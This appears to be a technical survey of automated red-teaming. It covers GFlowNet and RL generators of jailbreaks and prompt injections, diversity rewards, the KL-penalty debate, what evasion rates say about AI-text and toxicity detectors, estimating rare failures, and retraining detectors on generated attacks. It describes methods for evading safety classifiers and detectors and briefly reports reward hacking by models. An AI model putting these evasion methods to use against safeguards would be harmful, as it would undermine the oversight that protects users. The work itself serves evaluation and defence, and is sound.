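Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, change what training aims for. The generator should produce each sample with a probability proportional to its reward:

π(y) = R(y)/Z,

where Z is the sum of all rewards. Researchers have used the method to propose molecules, where many different candidates are worth more than one excellent candidate. Two prompts with rewards of 0.9 and 0.6 should appear in a ratio of three to two. Under a KL penalty with β = 0.1, if the reference model found them equally likely, the ratio would be e³, or about 20 to one.

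Z is impossible to compute, so earlier versions train an extra parameter to estimate it, and poor estimates can make the generator collapse anyway. Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, avoid Z by comparing two samples at a time. Their loss is

[log(π(y₁)/π(y₂)) − log(R(y₁)/R(y₂))]².

The pairwise loss is zero when the ratio of two samples' probabilities equals the ratio of their rewards, and the normalising constant Z cancels out. Training also skips pairs with nearly equal rewards, because the judge's scores vary between runs and such pairs contain mostly noise.

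A GFlowNet samples in proportion to reward, so it can produce mostly nonsense even when real attacks score higher. The judge, a safety classifier, gives nonsense toxicity scores of roughly 0.2 to 0.3. A generator that maximised reward would favour a real attack at 0.9, but a GFlowNet's output also depends on how many strings of each kind exist. If there were a thousand nonsense strings at 0.25 for each real attack at 0.9, real attacks would make up 0.4% of the output. In practice, nonsense outnumbers real attacks by far more than that.

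Kwon and colleagues set the reward to zero when a prompt's least fluent part, the k tokens that are least likely under a reference model, has an average log probability below a threshold. A threshold on the whole prompt's log probability works less well because the total depends on length. With a limit of −150, a fluent prompt of 60 tokens averaging −2.6 per token would fail at −156, while ten tokens of gibberish averaging −12 would pass at −120.

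They counted the distinct clusters of successful attacks under four versions of the reward.

| Reward | Attacks found, older loss | Attacks found, pairwise loss |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's score alone | 0 | 0 |
| Judge's score × reference model's probability | 14 | 20 |
| Judge's score, floor on the whole prompt | 65 | 78 |
| Judge's score, floor on the least likely tokens | 67 | 108 |

In the main comparison, each method had 1,024 prompts against the same small chat model. The third and last columns below are derived from the published success rates and cluster counts.

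| Method | Success rate | Successful prompts | Clusters | Successes per cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier reward only (PPO) | 92% | 939 | 3 | 313 |
| PPO with curiosity terms | 37% | 376 | 4 | 94 |
| Rainbow Teaming, an archive of styles and topics | 66% | 677 | 33 | 21 |
| Jailbreak-R1, a larger trained generator | 7% | 75 | 75 | 1 |
| Earlier GFlowNet | 94% | 960 | 18 | 54 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 93% | 948 | 134 | 7 |

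The curiosity terms added almost no variety here and reduced successes by more than half, a worse result than in the original study. Jailbreak-R1 has fewer clusters than Stable-GFlowNet only because it succeeds so rarely. Each of its successes formed its own cluster, so ranking methods by number of clusters partly repeats the ranking by success.

Kwon and colleagues also tested breadth without relying on clusters, by training the chat model to refuse one method's prompts and then attacking it with the other's. Stable-GFlowNet's prompts still succeeded 23% of the time against a model trained on the earlier GFlowNet's prompts, while the earlier method's prompts succeeded only 0.03% of the time against a model trained on Stable-GFlowNet's. The new prompts therefore seem to cover most of the weaknesses the old ones exploited, but not the reverse. On four chat models not used in training, Stable-GFlowNet's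 success rate dropped from 93% to between 15% and 51%, which means that many of the 134 clusters depend on quirks of one target.

### Penalising what earlier generators found

Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, look for variety across a series of generators. Each generator receives a piece of text and must write a prompt that makes a target model produce it. The reward is the log probability that the target produces the text. When trained with DPO, some generators learned to ask the target to repeat the text, which works but shows only that the target can repeat things.

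Li and colleagues then train again with a changed reward:

r(x) = log p_target(y | x) − λ·log p_earlier(x | y).

Here x is the prompt, y is the text it should draw out, and p_earlier is a weighted mixture of the generators from previous rounds. If the earlier generators are 60 times as likely to write one prompt as another, then at λ = 1 the rarer prompt earns the higher reward unless it is less than 1/60 as likely to draw out the text. Requests to repeat the text therefore earned less reward in the second round, and the generator moved to other strategies, such as opening with a topic or summary that leads naturally into the text.

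The method produced more varied prompts than DPO alone and reached a 100% success rate on a subset of AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests. But the penalty applies to the probability of particular prompts. A prompt that expresses the same idea in unfamiliar words has a low probability under the earlier generators, so it escapes much of the penalty.

### The dispute over the KL penalty

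Hong and colleagues kept the KL penalty to hold prompts close to natural language. Yin and colleagues argue for removing it. Both positions make more sense once the penalty is split in two:

KL(π‖π_ref) = −H(π) + H(π, π_ref).

H(π) is the generator's entropy, so penalising the divergence rewards variety. H(π, π_ref), the cross-entropy, measures how unlikely the generator's output is under the reference model, so the penalty also pulls the generator toward text that the reference model would produce. Yin and colleagues want only the reward for variety. Their reference model is a general-purpose language model that was not trained to write attacks, so a generator that stays close to it will have trouble finding any. They argue that staying close to the reference model protects good behaviour in ordinary training, but an attacker has to move far from its starting point.

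Li and colleagues' objective gives the two parts separate weights:

E[r] + β₁·H(π) − β₂·H(π, π_ref).

The same derivation as for the KL penalty gives the optimum

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β₂/β₁)·exp(r(y)/β₁).

When the weights β₁ and β₂ are equal, this is the usual optimum. With β₂ = 0, as Yin and colleagues propose, the reference model has no effect and every possible string, including gibberish, starts out equally likely. Li and colleagues choose a β₂ between zero and β₁.

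Partial anchoring is sensitive to the ratio s = β₂/β₁. Suppose that for each fluent prompt there are 10⁶⁰ gibberish strings, each 10⁸⁰ times less likely under the reference model. Before accounting for reward, the total weight of the gibberish relative to the fluent prompt is 10^(60 − 80s). This is 10⁻²⁰ at s = 1, 1 at s = 0.75, and 10²⁰ at s = 0.5. Below s = 0.75, whether gibberish dominates the samples depends on how much less reward it earns.

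Much of the evidence supports keeping some anchor. Weakening the penalty made the generator trained against GPTZero produce nonsense, and SHADE's fully fine-tuned model repeated a single token when it had no penalty. Hong and colleagues used a tiny KL weight and had to add a classifier that penalises gibberish in their experiments on instruction-following models. The closest test is the GFlowNet comparison, where the version that sampled in proportion to the judge's score found no attacks. Such sampling is the optimum above with β₂ = 0, β₁ = 1 and the logarithm of the score as the reward.

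Yin and colleagues ran into the same problem. They found that an entropy bonus alone makes prompts incoherent early in training, when there are few successes to learn from, so they switch the bonus off whenever entropy is above a cap of 0.5. If the unit is nats per token, the cap is equivalent to choosing among about 1.6 equally likely tokens at each step, which is far from random text. Below the cap, the bonus grows as the success rate falls. A separate rule gives extra weight to successes when they are rare.

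Against a model with a strong defence, the full method succeeded on 87% of single attempts, averaged over 13 sets of tasks. Standard GRPO with the KL penalty succeeded on 5%. The version with the entropy bonus but no extra weight on successes reached 57%, and the version with the extra weight but no entropy bonus reached 9%. The bonus matters, but none of these versions combines it with a KL penalty, so the results don't show that the penalty itself did harm.

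The two sides' results differ largely because their rewards score nonsense differently. In Yin and colleagues' experiments, the judge checks whether the target carried out a specific hidden instruction, and nonsense almost never makes it do so. The GFlowNet's judge gave nonsense about a quarter of the full score. A detector under test can even give nonsense the best score. Removing the anchor is therefore reasonable when nonsense can't earn the reward, but dangerous when testing a detector unless a reward gate blocks nonsense first.

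Kwon and colleagues' results suggest a middle course. They found 14 to 20 clusters of attacks when they used the reference model's probability as a multiplier, and 65 to 108 when they set a floor on it instead. A multiplier keeps favouring the most ordinary prompts, which supports Yin and colleagues' complaint, while a floor treats all prompts above it alike. The best-performing floor still needs the reference model, so these results aren't evidence for dropping it.

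### New strategies or new wording

These diversity terms are all computed from words, embeddings or probabilities. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a generator can satisfy such terms by rewording a few strategies. It examines two generators of prompt injections, PISmith and the earlier RL-Hammer. RL-Hammer's developers had tried rewarding low word overlap and large embedding distance, and reported that the generator achieved both by changing letter case and wording or by adding irrelevant text. PISmith's bonus is for randomness in individual tokens, and it shrinks once half the attempts succeed, which is when the generator has found attacks it can repeat.

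Embeddings miss the repetition partly because they mostly reflect details of the task. Two injections that use the same trick, one to send an email and the other to move money, can have quite different embeddings.

He and colleagues tested whether more successes meant broader coverage. They ran both generators against a four-billion-parameter agent, a model that uses tools to carry out tasks. PISmith succeeded at least once on 69% of the 560 training tasks, and RL-Hammer on 33%. They then trained the agent to resist each collection of attacks and tested it with three unseen kinds of attack on 40 new tasks. The most successful of the three worked on 19 tasks (47.5%) after the agent was trained on PISmith's collection, and on 11 (27.5%) after it was trained on RL-Hammer's. PISmith's collection gave the worse result in three of the four comparisons, but the other three comparisons differed by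 only one or two tasks. The results show that a higher success rate doesn't guarantee broader coverage, but they are only weak evidence that it makes coverage worse.

Their remedy is a reward for strategies that the generator hasn't used before. It works in four steps:

1. A language model reads each successful injection and describes, without the details of the task, how it diverts the agent.
2. A program embeds these descriptions and learns a dictionary, a small set of basic strategies whose combinations approximate all the descriptions.
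3. For a new injection, the program finds the dictionary entries that best reconstruct its description. A language model then rates from 1 to 5 how fully those entries explain the injection, and the program rescales the rating to an explainability score, ES, between 0 and 1.
4. The coverage reward is

r_cov = success × (1 − ES),

where success is 1 or 0.

A successful injection with a rating of 5 gets no coverage reward, and one with a rating of 2 gets 0.75. Broken text gets nothing because it doesn't succeed. The training algorithm standardises the coverage and success rewards separately before adding them, so the all-or-nothing success reward doesn't dominate.

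The dictionary has to change during training, because otherwise the generator could find one strategy missing from it and repeat that strategy indefinitely. It also has to keep old strategies, or the generator could return to them. He and colleagues rebuild it at regular intervals, keeping the old entries and adding only descriptions that the current dictionary explains poorly.

They also used the score to measure coverage, by checking how well each generator's dictionary explained a family of attacks that none of the generators had trained on. On the same agent, RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20, an average rating of 1.8 out of 5, and PISmith's stagnated or fell. The new generator reached about 0.60, a rating of 3.4, and succeeded on 71% of the training tasks, slightly more than PISmith. After the agent trained on the new generator's attacks, the most successful unseen attack worked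 on 2.5% or 20% of the 40 tasks, depending on the training method. The lowest rates for the two older collections were 12.5% and 27.5%. The new collection also did best on a second agent, with rates of 5% and 10%, against 15% and 25%.

The collections also differed in size and in how the researchers sampled from them, so the coverage reward may not account for all of the improvement. The outside check used only one family of attacks and relied on the same kind of language-model ratings that supplied the reward. A generator can earn the coverage reward with a familiar strategy if the rating model fails to recognise it, and training will favour any wording that causes this mistake. Sorting by hand a few hundred attacks from late in training would show how often this happens.

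## What a high evasion rate says about a detector

On average, StealthRL's rewrites evaded four detectors 97.6% of the time. A university can largely judge from this figure whether a determined student could get past its detector, because students choose what they hand in. But the figure is almost no help in estimating how many AI-written essays the university missed last term, because nobody knows how many of its students used a generator like StealthRL.

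### Whether someone can beat it

One valid, easy attack is enough to show that a detector can be beaten, because the person trying to evade it picks the input and has no reason to pick one it handles well. If a detector catches 99% of ordinary AI text but misses the text produced by a free program, the 99% applies only to people who aren't trying to evade it. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call this use of red-teaming an "existence proof". It supplies examples of failure, sometimes of a type nobody had thought of, without counting them.

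On this view, the resources the attack needs and the quality of its output matter, but the samples' difference from ordinary text doesn't. Ranganath and Ramesh assume an attacker who sees a detector's scores but not its internals, and who needs a fluent paraphrase that keeps the meaning. Once trained, the generator no longer queries the detector, so a detection service couldn't spot the attacker by looking for repeated submissions of the same essay.

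Their final generator probably fails the fluency condition. The gentler generator from their smaller evaluation is better evidence against the detectors, because it evaded detection nearly as often and a student could plausibly hand in its rewrites.

Showing that a detector can be evaded is a poor way to choose between detectors, because nearly every detector fails on something. A more useful measure is how much effort an attacker needs to produce one usable evasion, including discarded attempts.

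### How often it will fail in use

A detector's error rate depends on the population as well as the detector. Chouldechova and colleagues treat every attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying quantity, and ask researchers to define that quantity in three parts: what counts as success, which distribution the attacker's goals come from, and the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's knowledge and resources. For a detector, these become the definition of a valid evasion, the mix of content people submit, and the attacker's access and number of attempts. A rate published without these definitions describes only the test that produced it.

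The number of attempts alone can account for a large gap in success rates. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study in which one method of attacking a chatbot succeeded on 89% of requests and an older method on 31%. The newer method had 392 attempts at each request, and the older method had one. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts. They also sent requests with no attack to the chat version of Llama 2, trying each one 50 times, and 83% succeeded at least once. The best of 17 published attacks on that model had a reported rate of 88%.

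Searching for failures also biases later comparisons. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), who study misbehaviour by language models at the UK AI Security Institute, accept tuning a test until a failure appears as a form of red-teaming. But they warn against drawing conclusions from the effect of then changing one feature of the tuned test. The failure rate will probably fall whichever feature is changed, because the tester picked a set-up where it was unusually high.

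The same problem affects comparisons between detectors. If a tester trains a generator against detector A and then runs its samples through detector B, B will usually look stronger even if the two are equally good, because training selected the samples for their effect on A. A fair comparison requires training a separate generator against each detector with the same budget, as Nicks and colleagues did.

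### One set of figures for both questions

Ranganath and Ramesh's four detectors caught, on average, 45% of ordinary AI texts and 2.4% of the trained generator's rewrites. Let q be the share of AI texts in use that come from such generators. The share of AI texts caught is then

0.45·(1 − q) + 0.024·q.

The last column of the table also assumes that 20% of submitted texts are AI-written and that the detector wrongly flags 1% of the human-written ones.

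| q | AI texts caught | Flagged texts that are AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 92% |
| 0.05 | 43% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 24% | 86% |
| 1 | 2.4% | 38% |

Someone worried about security looks at the bottom row, because any student can choose to be in it. Someone forecasting next term's results needs to know which row applies, which testing with the generator can't reveal. Training a stronger generator hardly improves the forecast, because at q = 0.05, lowering the 2.4% to zero changes the overall detection rate by about 0.1 percentage points.

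The last column shows the harm to honest writers. Out of 1,000 texts, the detector wrongly flags eight human ones at every value of q, but the number of AI texts it flags drops from 90 to about five in the bottom row, so most of its accusations there are false.

A less effective evasion method can reduce the share of AI texts caught by more than a trained generator does if more people use it. The same detectors caught 28% of AI texts after one ordinary paraphrase. If 30% of AI texts had been through a paraphraser and 5% through a trained generator, the detectors would catch about 38% overall, seven points fewer than with no evasion. Paraphrasing would account for five of those points.

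These calculations treat q as fixed, but it probably depends on how an institution uses the detector. A university that starts punishing students whose work is flagged gives them a reason to evade the detector, so a value of q measured before the policy may be too low afterwards.

### Auditing the samples that evaded

The mixture formula takes every evasion at face value. When a generator can leave the target class, someone has to check.

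Suppose a generator writes 1,000 comments that are meant to be toxic, and a forum's filter passes 976 of them. A moderator inspects 100 of the 976, chosen at random, and finds that 40 are really toxic. The estimated share of samples that are valid evasions is

0.976 × 0.40 = 0.39.

With 100 inspections, the 95% interval for the 40% is about 31% to 50%, so the share of valid evasions is between 30% and 49%. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the audit, and halving it would take about 400 inspections in total.

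As with the altered Android apps, the evasion rate differs from this share because it also depends on the 24 comments that the filter caught. If all 24 were toxic, the filter missed 390 of 414 toxic comments, or 94%. If none were, it missed all 390. So the audit more than halved the generator's apparent output of useful samples, but the filter still looks almost as bad as before.

Invalid samples protect a detector from attackers who post without reading, but do little against a person who reads each comment first. That person can discard the harmless ones, and would need about 2.6 comments on average to get one that is toxic and passes the detector.

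False positives affect the evasion rate more when the detector catches a fair number of samples. If the filter had passed 600 of the 1,000 comments, and 40% of those were toxic, the evasion rate could be anywhere from 37.5% to 100%, depending on how many of the 400 caught comments were toxic. An audit should therefore cover the samples the detector caught as well as those it passed.

Auditors make mistakes too. Chouldechova and colleagues give the formula that links an observed success rate to the true one. Applied to the audit, it is

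observed share = TPR·a + FPR·(1 − a),

where a is the true share of valid samples, and TPR and FPR are the auditor's own true and false positive rates. Solving for a gives (observed − FPR)/(TPR − FPR). If the moderator recognises 90% of toxic comments but also calls 15% of harmless ones toxic, the 40% becomes 33%, and the share of valid evasions falls from 39% to about 33%. The interval widens to between 20% and 45%, because the division magnifies the sampling error.

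This correction requires an auditor's false-alarm and miss rates, not just its overall accuracy. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems, and a judge is 80% accurate on both. The measured success rates are still 60% and 46%, because the judge counts more failed attacks as successes on the first system and misses more successful attacks on the second. A judge's error rates may also differ between two generators' outputs, so they need to be measured on each.

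The definition of a valid sample can matter more than sampling error. Chouldechova and colleagues reread ten test prompts that an earlier study had listed as violating OpenAI's policy on political activity. They judged that answering one would clearly break the policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. The valid share is 10% if the borderline prompts are excluded and 80% if they are included, a far wider range than any sampling error here. Auditors therefore need a written rule for what counts as valid before they start.

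### Checks that can reveal drift

Testing on a detector that played no part in the reward can show whether the generator has only learned one detector's quirks. Lower evasion on the held-out detector is a warning of drift but not proof, since the training detector may have a real weakness that the other lacks. High evasion on it is also ambiguous. StealthRL's evasion transferred fully to Binoculars, but strange writing fools both Binoculars and one of the training detectors, so the transfer may reflect a shared weakness rather than more realistic text. RealGen's images also did better on a held-out detector, but that detector's scores barely tracked realism across other generators. Ten held-out detectors that work the same way provide little more evidence than one, so it is more useful to test on one that works differently, such as the style detector Rivera Soto and colleagues used.

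Blind human ratings catch flaws that detectors all miss. Raters who don't know which samples are generated, and who see ordinary content mixed in, will notice garbled sentences and extra limbs. They won't notice that a fluent rewrite has reversed the original's conclusion unless they also see the original. They also won't object to samples outside the class the generator was meant to produce, such as an accurate answer from a generator that was supposed to invent claims, because such an answer reads well. And since people usually rate samples one at a time, they can give good marks to a thousand variations on a single attack.

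Validity audits catch samples that no longer belong to the target class, but they have the same difficulty with repetition, and a valid sample may still be one that no person would send. Every sample of AI-written text is valid, so it is more useful to audit whether a student or spammer would be willing to use the text.

Of these checks, only comparison with attacks collected in the wild bears directly on whether the generator's samples are representative. Its weakness is that the collection may leave out attacks that evaded detection. A forum's record of removed comments, for example, includes comments that its filter missed only if users reported them. If the generator's samples look unlike the collection, they may have drifted from real attacks, or they may resemble real attacks that nobody caught. Having people label a random sample of everything the filter passed would address this,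 but it is slow. If one passed comment in 1,000 is toxic, reading 10,000 of them would turn up about ten.

### Working back from a found failure to its rate

Finding a failure by search usually doesn't show how likely that failure was. Researchers who study rare misbehaviour in language models have developed ways to estimate this probability, and some of these methods also apply to detectors.

The chance that a model misbehaves on a particular prompt, over many replies, is different from the chance that it misbehaves on a prompt drawn at random from some population. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) studies random inputs and distinguishes this from work on a single fixed prompt.

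Repeating a single prompt is often enough to estimate how often it produces a given behaviour. In *WeirdChat* (2026), Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues used automated search to find more than 1,300 patterns of odd or dangerous behaviour in six open-weight language models, then sampled many replies to estimate the rate of each. Some behaviours appeared in 1% of replies and others almost every time. The search also exploited loose definitions. An early judge for one category counted a harmless suggestion as dangerous advice, so people had to review the transcripts and tighten the judge's rules over several rounds.

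Repetition fails when the behaviour is very rare. If it appears in one reply in 100,000, then 1,000 replies will contain no example 99% of the time. Importance sampling gets around this by drawing replies from a different model that misbehaves more often, then weighting each reply to correct for the change. Let p(y) be the probability of reply y under the original model, q(y) its probability under the modified one, and s(y) be 1 if the reply shows the behaviour and 0 if not. (This q is a distribution and has nothing to do with the share of evaders above.) The rate under the original model is

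P = average of s(y)·p(y)/q(y), over replies drawn from q.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies this to harmful replies. The estimate is right on average if the modified model can produce every reply the original can, but its reliability depends heavily on which modified model is used.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, trained generators to write realistic prompts and rewarded them with a related quantity, the propensity bound. This is a lower bound on how often and how strongly a model's replies meet a written description, according to 3Blue1Brown's page about the lab, *3b1b Talent*. Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* that the bound gives training a usable signal even when the original model almost never shows the behaviour, because it uses replies from a modified model, adjusted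 for their likelihood under the original.

A bound of this type follows from the fact that the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms. If the modified model always shows the behaviour,

log P ≥ average of log(p(y)/q(y)), over replies drawn from q.

Suppose the modified model gives one of two bad replies, each half the time. The original gives one of them with probability 1 in 1,000 and the other with probability 1 in 100,000. The ratios of the original's probabilities to the modified model's are 0.002 and 0.00002. Their average, 0.00101, is the original's exact rate of bad replies, and the bound is √(0.002 × 0.00002) = 0.0002. The bound is about five times too low here, but an underestimate is safe for someone who wants to claim that a failure is real.

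Each of these figures is the rate for one prompt. A prompt that makes a chatbot misbehave 30% of the time adds nothing to the chatbot's failure rate in use if nobody sends that prompt.

A tester could apply the same formula to a trained generator, treating it as the modified model and the reference model as the original. In the earlier example with three kinds of output, the generator at β = 0.1 wrote realistic evasive text 92% of the time and nonsense 5% of the time, so about 97% of its samples evaded. Realistic evasive text made up 9.99% of the reference model's output, so each such sample gets a weight of 0.0999/0.92, or about 0.11. Each nonsense sample gets 0.0001/0.05, or 0.002. The weighted evasion rate is 0.92 × 0.11 + 0.05 × 0.002, or 10%, the same as the reference model's rate.

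For a failure this common, the tester could have sampled the reference model directly and got the same answer. The method is worth using only for detectors that rarely miss anything, and mode collapse can ruin the estimate for those detectors. Suppose the reference model has ten evasive patterns, each making up 1% of its output, and the trained generator writes one of them almost always and each of the others once in 10,000 samples. In 41% of tests with 1,000 samples, none of the other nine patterns appears and the estimate is 1% instead of 10%. If one sample from the nine does appear, its weight is 100 and the estimate jumps to 11%. The estimate is correct on average but far off in a large share of tests, and nothing in the samples reveals the error.

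It is also possible to design the reward so that the samples come out in the right proportions. Li and colleagues, in their work on investigator agents, point out that their objective has a special case. If the reward is the log probability that a prompt produces a given reply, and the entropy and fluency weights are both 1, the optimum is

π*(x) ∝ p(x)·p(y | x),

where x is the prompt, y the reply and p the target model. By Bayes' rule, this is the distribution of prompts that probably came before that reply, if the prompts had been written by the model itself. The equivalent for a detector is a generator whose samples match the reference model's output in every way except that they all evade. Such samples would be representative of the reference model's evaders, though still not of the evaders that people actually send.

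### Estimating rare failures from ordinary inputs

Other methods start from a stated population and reach into its tail. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast the worst case in a large deployment from a small test. They estimate p, the probability of the behaviour, for each prompt in the test, and convert it to a score

ψ = −log(−log p).

Extreme value theory suggests that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score decreases linearly with that score. A line fitted to the ten highest scores can therefore be extended to estimate the share of prompts above scores higher than any observed.

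Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a one-in-a-million (10⁻⁶) chance of producing the behaviour, and the worst in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, ignoring the minus sign. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in prompts, it will be 2.67 for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 1.78 for the worst in 100,000, so the latter should produce the behaviour about 1.7% of the time.

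Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the truth. But the line they extrapolate from depends on only ten points, and the method assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution. A trained generator's samples break that assumption by design. Jones and colleagues note that optimising for a behaviour can turn up cases too rare to occur in practice, and can also miss behaviours by searching in the wrong place.

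Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, search for severe cases without losing their probability. They draw a set of random prompts, measure how severe each reply is, and keep the worst tenth. They then generate new prompts from those, accepting only ones that are at least as severe, and repeat until some prompts reach the target. If two such rounds precede a set in which 20 prompts out of 100 reach the target, the estimated probability is

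0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.002.

It would take about 500 prompts to see one such failure by plain sampling, and thousands to get a reasonable estimate. The method suits detectors well because it needs a graded measure of how close each sample is to failing, and the detector's score provides that measure.

An estimated probability is only as good as the starting distribution. Eshra and colleagues build their prompts by turning random numbers into the nearest tokens of another language model, and the probabilities changed substantially when they switched to a different one. They describe the results as controlled reference measures for comparing models and warn against reading them as rates in deployment.

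The best evidence that the source of the samples matters comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took a uniform sample of real ChatGPT conversations and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They compared the resulting forecasts with ones based on "challenging prompts", real prompts that had previously led to misbehaviour. For types of misbehaviour whose real rate changed by at least half after a release, forecasts from the uniform sample got the direction of the change right 92% of the time. Forecasts from the challenging prompts got it right 54% of the time, little better than chance.

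These were failures of language models, not of detectors, and the method also made large errors. It forecast 1.7 cases of one form of reward hacking per 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35. For the newest model, the method did about as well overall as assuming no change from the previous release. Still, a set of hard cases was a poor guide to change, even though every case came from a real user.

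A forum could copy this design by having people label a uniform sample of last month's comments, since readers can usually tell whether a comment is toxic. A university can't do the same for AI-written essays because readers usually can't tell whether a student wrote an essay, so a random sample would lack the labels that the calculation needs.

### How real evaders behave

There is little public evidence on what evaders do, and most of it is about whether attacks work rather than how common they are. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) concerns how users perceive fraudulent web pages built to evade detectors. Studies of this type can test validity by showing whether a page that evades the detector still deceives its victim, but they don't show what share of phishing pages were altered to evade detection.

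Companies that run popular services hold better data, and they can share patterns from it while keeping the records private. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations between chatbots and users in a mental health crisis. OpenAI and Anthropic scanned real chats and sent Transluce anonymised patterns, but not the conversations themselves, and Transluce used these patterns to make its simulated users more realistic. A detection company could help testers in a similar way by publishing how long flagged texts are, how often people resubmit an edited version, and how much they change between attempts.

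Even that would cover only people who submit their texts to the detector more than once. Someone who downloads a trained generator and uses it once leaves no such trace, so the value of q for the most effective attacks is the hardest to measure. For now, a forecast of how often a text detector will fail needs a row for each value of q that seems plausible, as in the table above.

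## Training detectors on the generated samples

Generated samples that are a poor guide to how often a detector fails may still be useful for repairing it. A tester trains the generator against the current detector, collects the samples the detector misses, labels them as members of the target class and adds them to the detector's training data. The retrained detector then supplies the reward for the next round. The samples don't need to be representative, since a training set can include rare cases on purpose, but their labels must be correct, and what the detector learns from them must generalise to other content.

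### How bad samples spoil the detector

Wrong labels harm the detector most directly. In Yang and colleagues' system, an accurate answer that the checks miss enters the training data labelled as unsupported, which trains the detector to flag accurate answers.

A generator that has collapsed onto a few patterns produces clustered label errors, which can mislead a detector more than the same number of scattered ones. Suppose the training set has 1,000 answers labelled accurate and 1,000 labelled unsupported, but 300 of the second group are really accurate. If nothing distinguishes those 300 from the other accurate answers, 23% of all accurate answers (300 of 1,300) carry the wrong label. The detector will tend to score accurate answers at about 0.23, which is harmless at a threshold of 0.5. If instead all 300 begin by restating the question, and only 50 other answers do, all correctly labelled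 accurate, the detector learns that such answers are unsupported 86% of the time (300 of 350) and flags every accurate answer that begins this way.

Correctly labelled samples can also train a detector on the wrong feature. If a round's evasive essays are all garbled in the same way, the detector can learn to catch them all by flagging the garbling. That won't help it catch fluent generated essays, and it may also flag essays by people who write badly.

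Adding many generated samples also unbalances the classes. In *Fight Poison with Poison*, Duan, Zhou and Li (2026) alternate between updating a text detector and a rewriting model. They label every rewrite as machine-written, including rewrites of human texts, so a training set that began half human ends up with three machine-written texts for every human one. That ratio triples the odds the detector assigns to "machine-written", so a text that should score 0.5 scores 0.75. They warn that the imbalance can destabilise training and bias it toward artifacts of the rewriting, so they give the rewrites a lower weight. A weight of one half would reduce the ratio to two to one.

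### Steering an image generator toward a detector's mistakes

*Where Detectors Fail*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, runs the loop for synthetic images with a method called PROBE. Its generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4, follows the detector's gradients. For an image x, the evasion loss is

−log(1 − D(x)),

where D(x) is the detector's probability that the image is fake. Lowering that probability from 0.9 to 0.5 reduces the loss by 1.61, while lowering it from 0.5 to 0.1 reduces it by only 0.59. Most of the pressure therefore falls on images that the detector still catches.

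A second term keeps the images realistic. For each caption, the original generator makes an image x₀ from the same starting noise, and the full loss is

−log(1 − D(x)) + λ·‖γ(x) − γ(x₀)‖²,

averaged over images. Here γ stands for the features that an older image-recognition network, VGG-19, extracts from a picture, and λ is a weight. The term plays the part of a KL penalty but compares images one by one. Because the original images all differ, it should also discourage collapse onto a single picture.

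The researchers made one pass through 20,000 captions and kept the images produced during it, so the set ranges from nearly ordinary images to fully steered ones. They then fine-tuned the detector on equal parts of its original training data and the new images, which they paired with real photographs of similar scenes.

The detectors were tested on seven benchmarks made up mostly of images from generators they had not been trained on. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on real images and the accuracy on fakes, rose from 63.5% to 78.1% for a detector built on ResNet-50, a standard image network. It rose from 87.4% to 93.9% for one built on DINOv2, a larger and more recent network.

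Some of the gain comes from having more fakes to train on. On five of the benchmarks, fine-tuning ResNet-50 on ordinary Stable Diffusion images added 4.6 points, compared with 7.7 for ordinary images with pixels altered to fool the detector and 13.1 for PROBE's images.

The average also hides complete failures. On images from DALL·E 3, the ResNet-50 detector went from 54.5% to 90.2%. On images from BigGAN, an older generator with a different design, it went from 50.0% to 49.4%, which is about chance. The researchers found that BigGAN's images are far from PROBE's in the detector's internal representation, so training on PROBE's images did not help it detect them. The DINOv2 detector rose from 80.2% to 95.0% on BigGAN images.

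All these figures may be inflated, because the researchers checked accuracy on all the datasets after each epoch of fine-tuning to decide when to stop. The test benchmarks may therefore have influenced which version of the detector they reported.

### A second round with an unchanging generator

Yang and colleagues tested whether the generator needs to keep learning. They ran two rounds with a four-billion-parameter model and scored the detector on eleven public test sets of unsupported claims. In a control, the untrained base model wrote the unsupported claims in both rounds, and the detector received the same amount of training. The table gives the average macro-F1 score (F1 averaged over the two classes).

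| Generator | Before | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained against the detector | 82.5 | 83.8 | 84.4 |
| Unchanging | 82.5 | 83.3 | 73.6 |

In the first round, the fixed generator provided most of the benefit. In the second, it made the detector worse than it had been at the start, by 1 to 22 points depending on the test set.

Yang and colleagues argue that samples from a fixed generator soon become too easy to teach the detector anything. That would explain a plateau, but not a fall of almost ten points. One possible cause is that they train only on samples that the detector catches in some runs and misses in others, which concentrates labelling errors as the detector improves. Suppose 30 of 1,000 generated answers are accurate, and so mislabelled, and always pass this filter. If the detector is unsure about half of the 970 correctly labelled samples, 6% of the selected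 samples are mislabelled. Once it is unsure about only 5% of the correctly labelled samples, the share is 38%. It isn't clear whether the control used this filter, and overfitting to patterns in one model's output could produce the same fall.

Even with a trained generator, scores fell on three test sets in the second round, though they rose on eight. One of the three comes from RAGTruth, the dataset the detector was first trained on, where the score fell from 93.5 before the loop to 88.1 after it.

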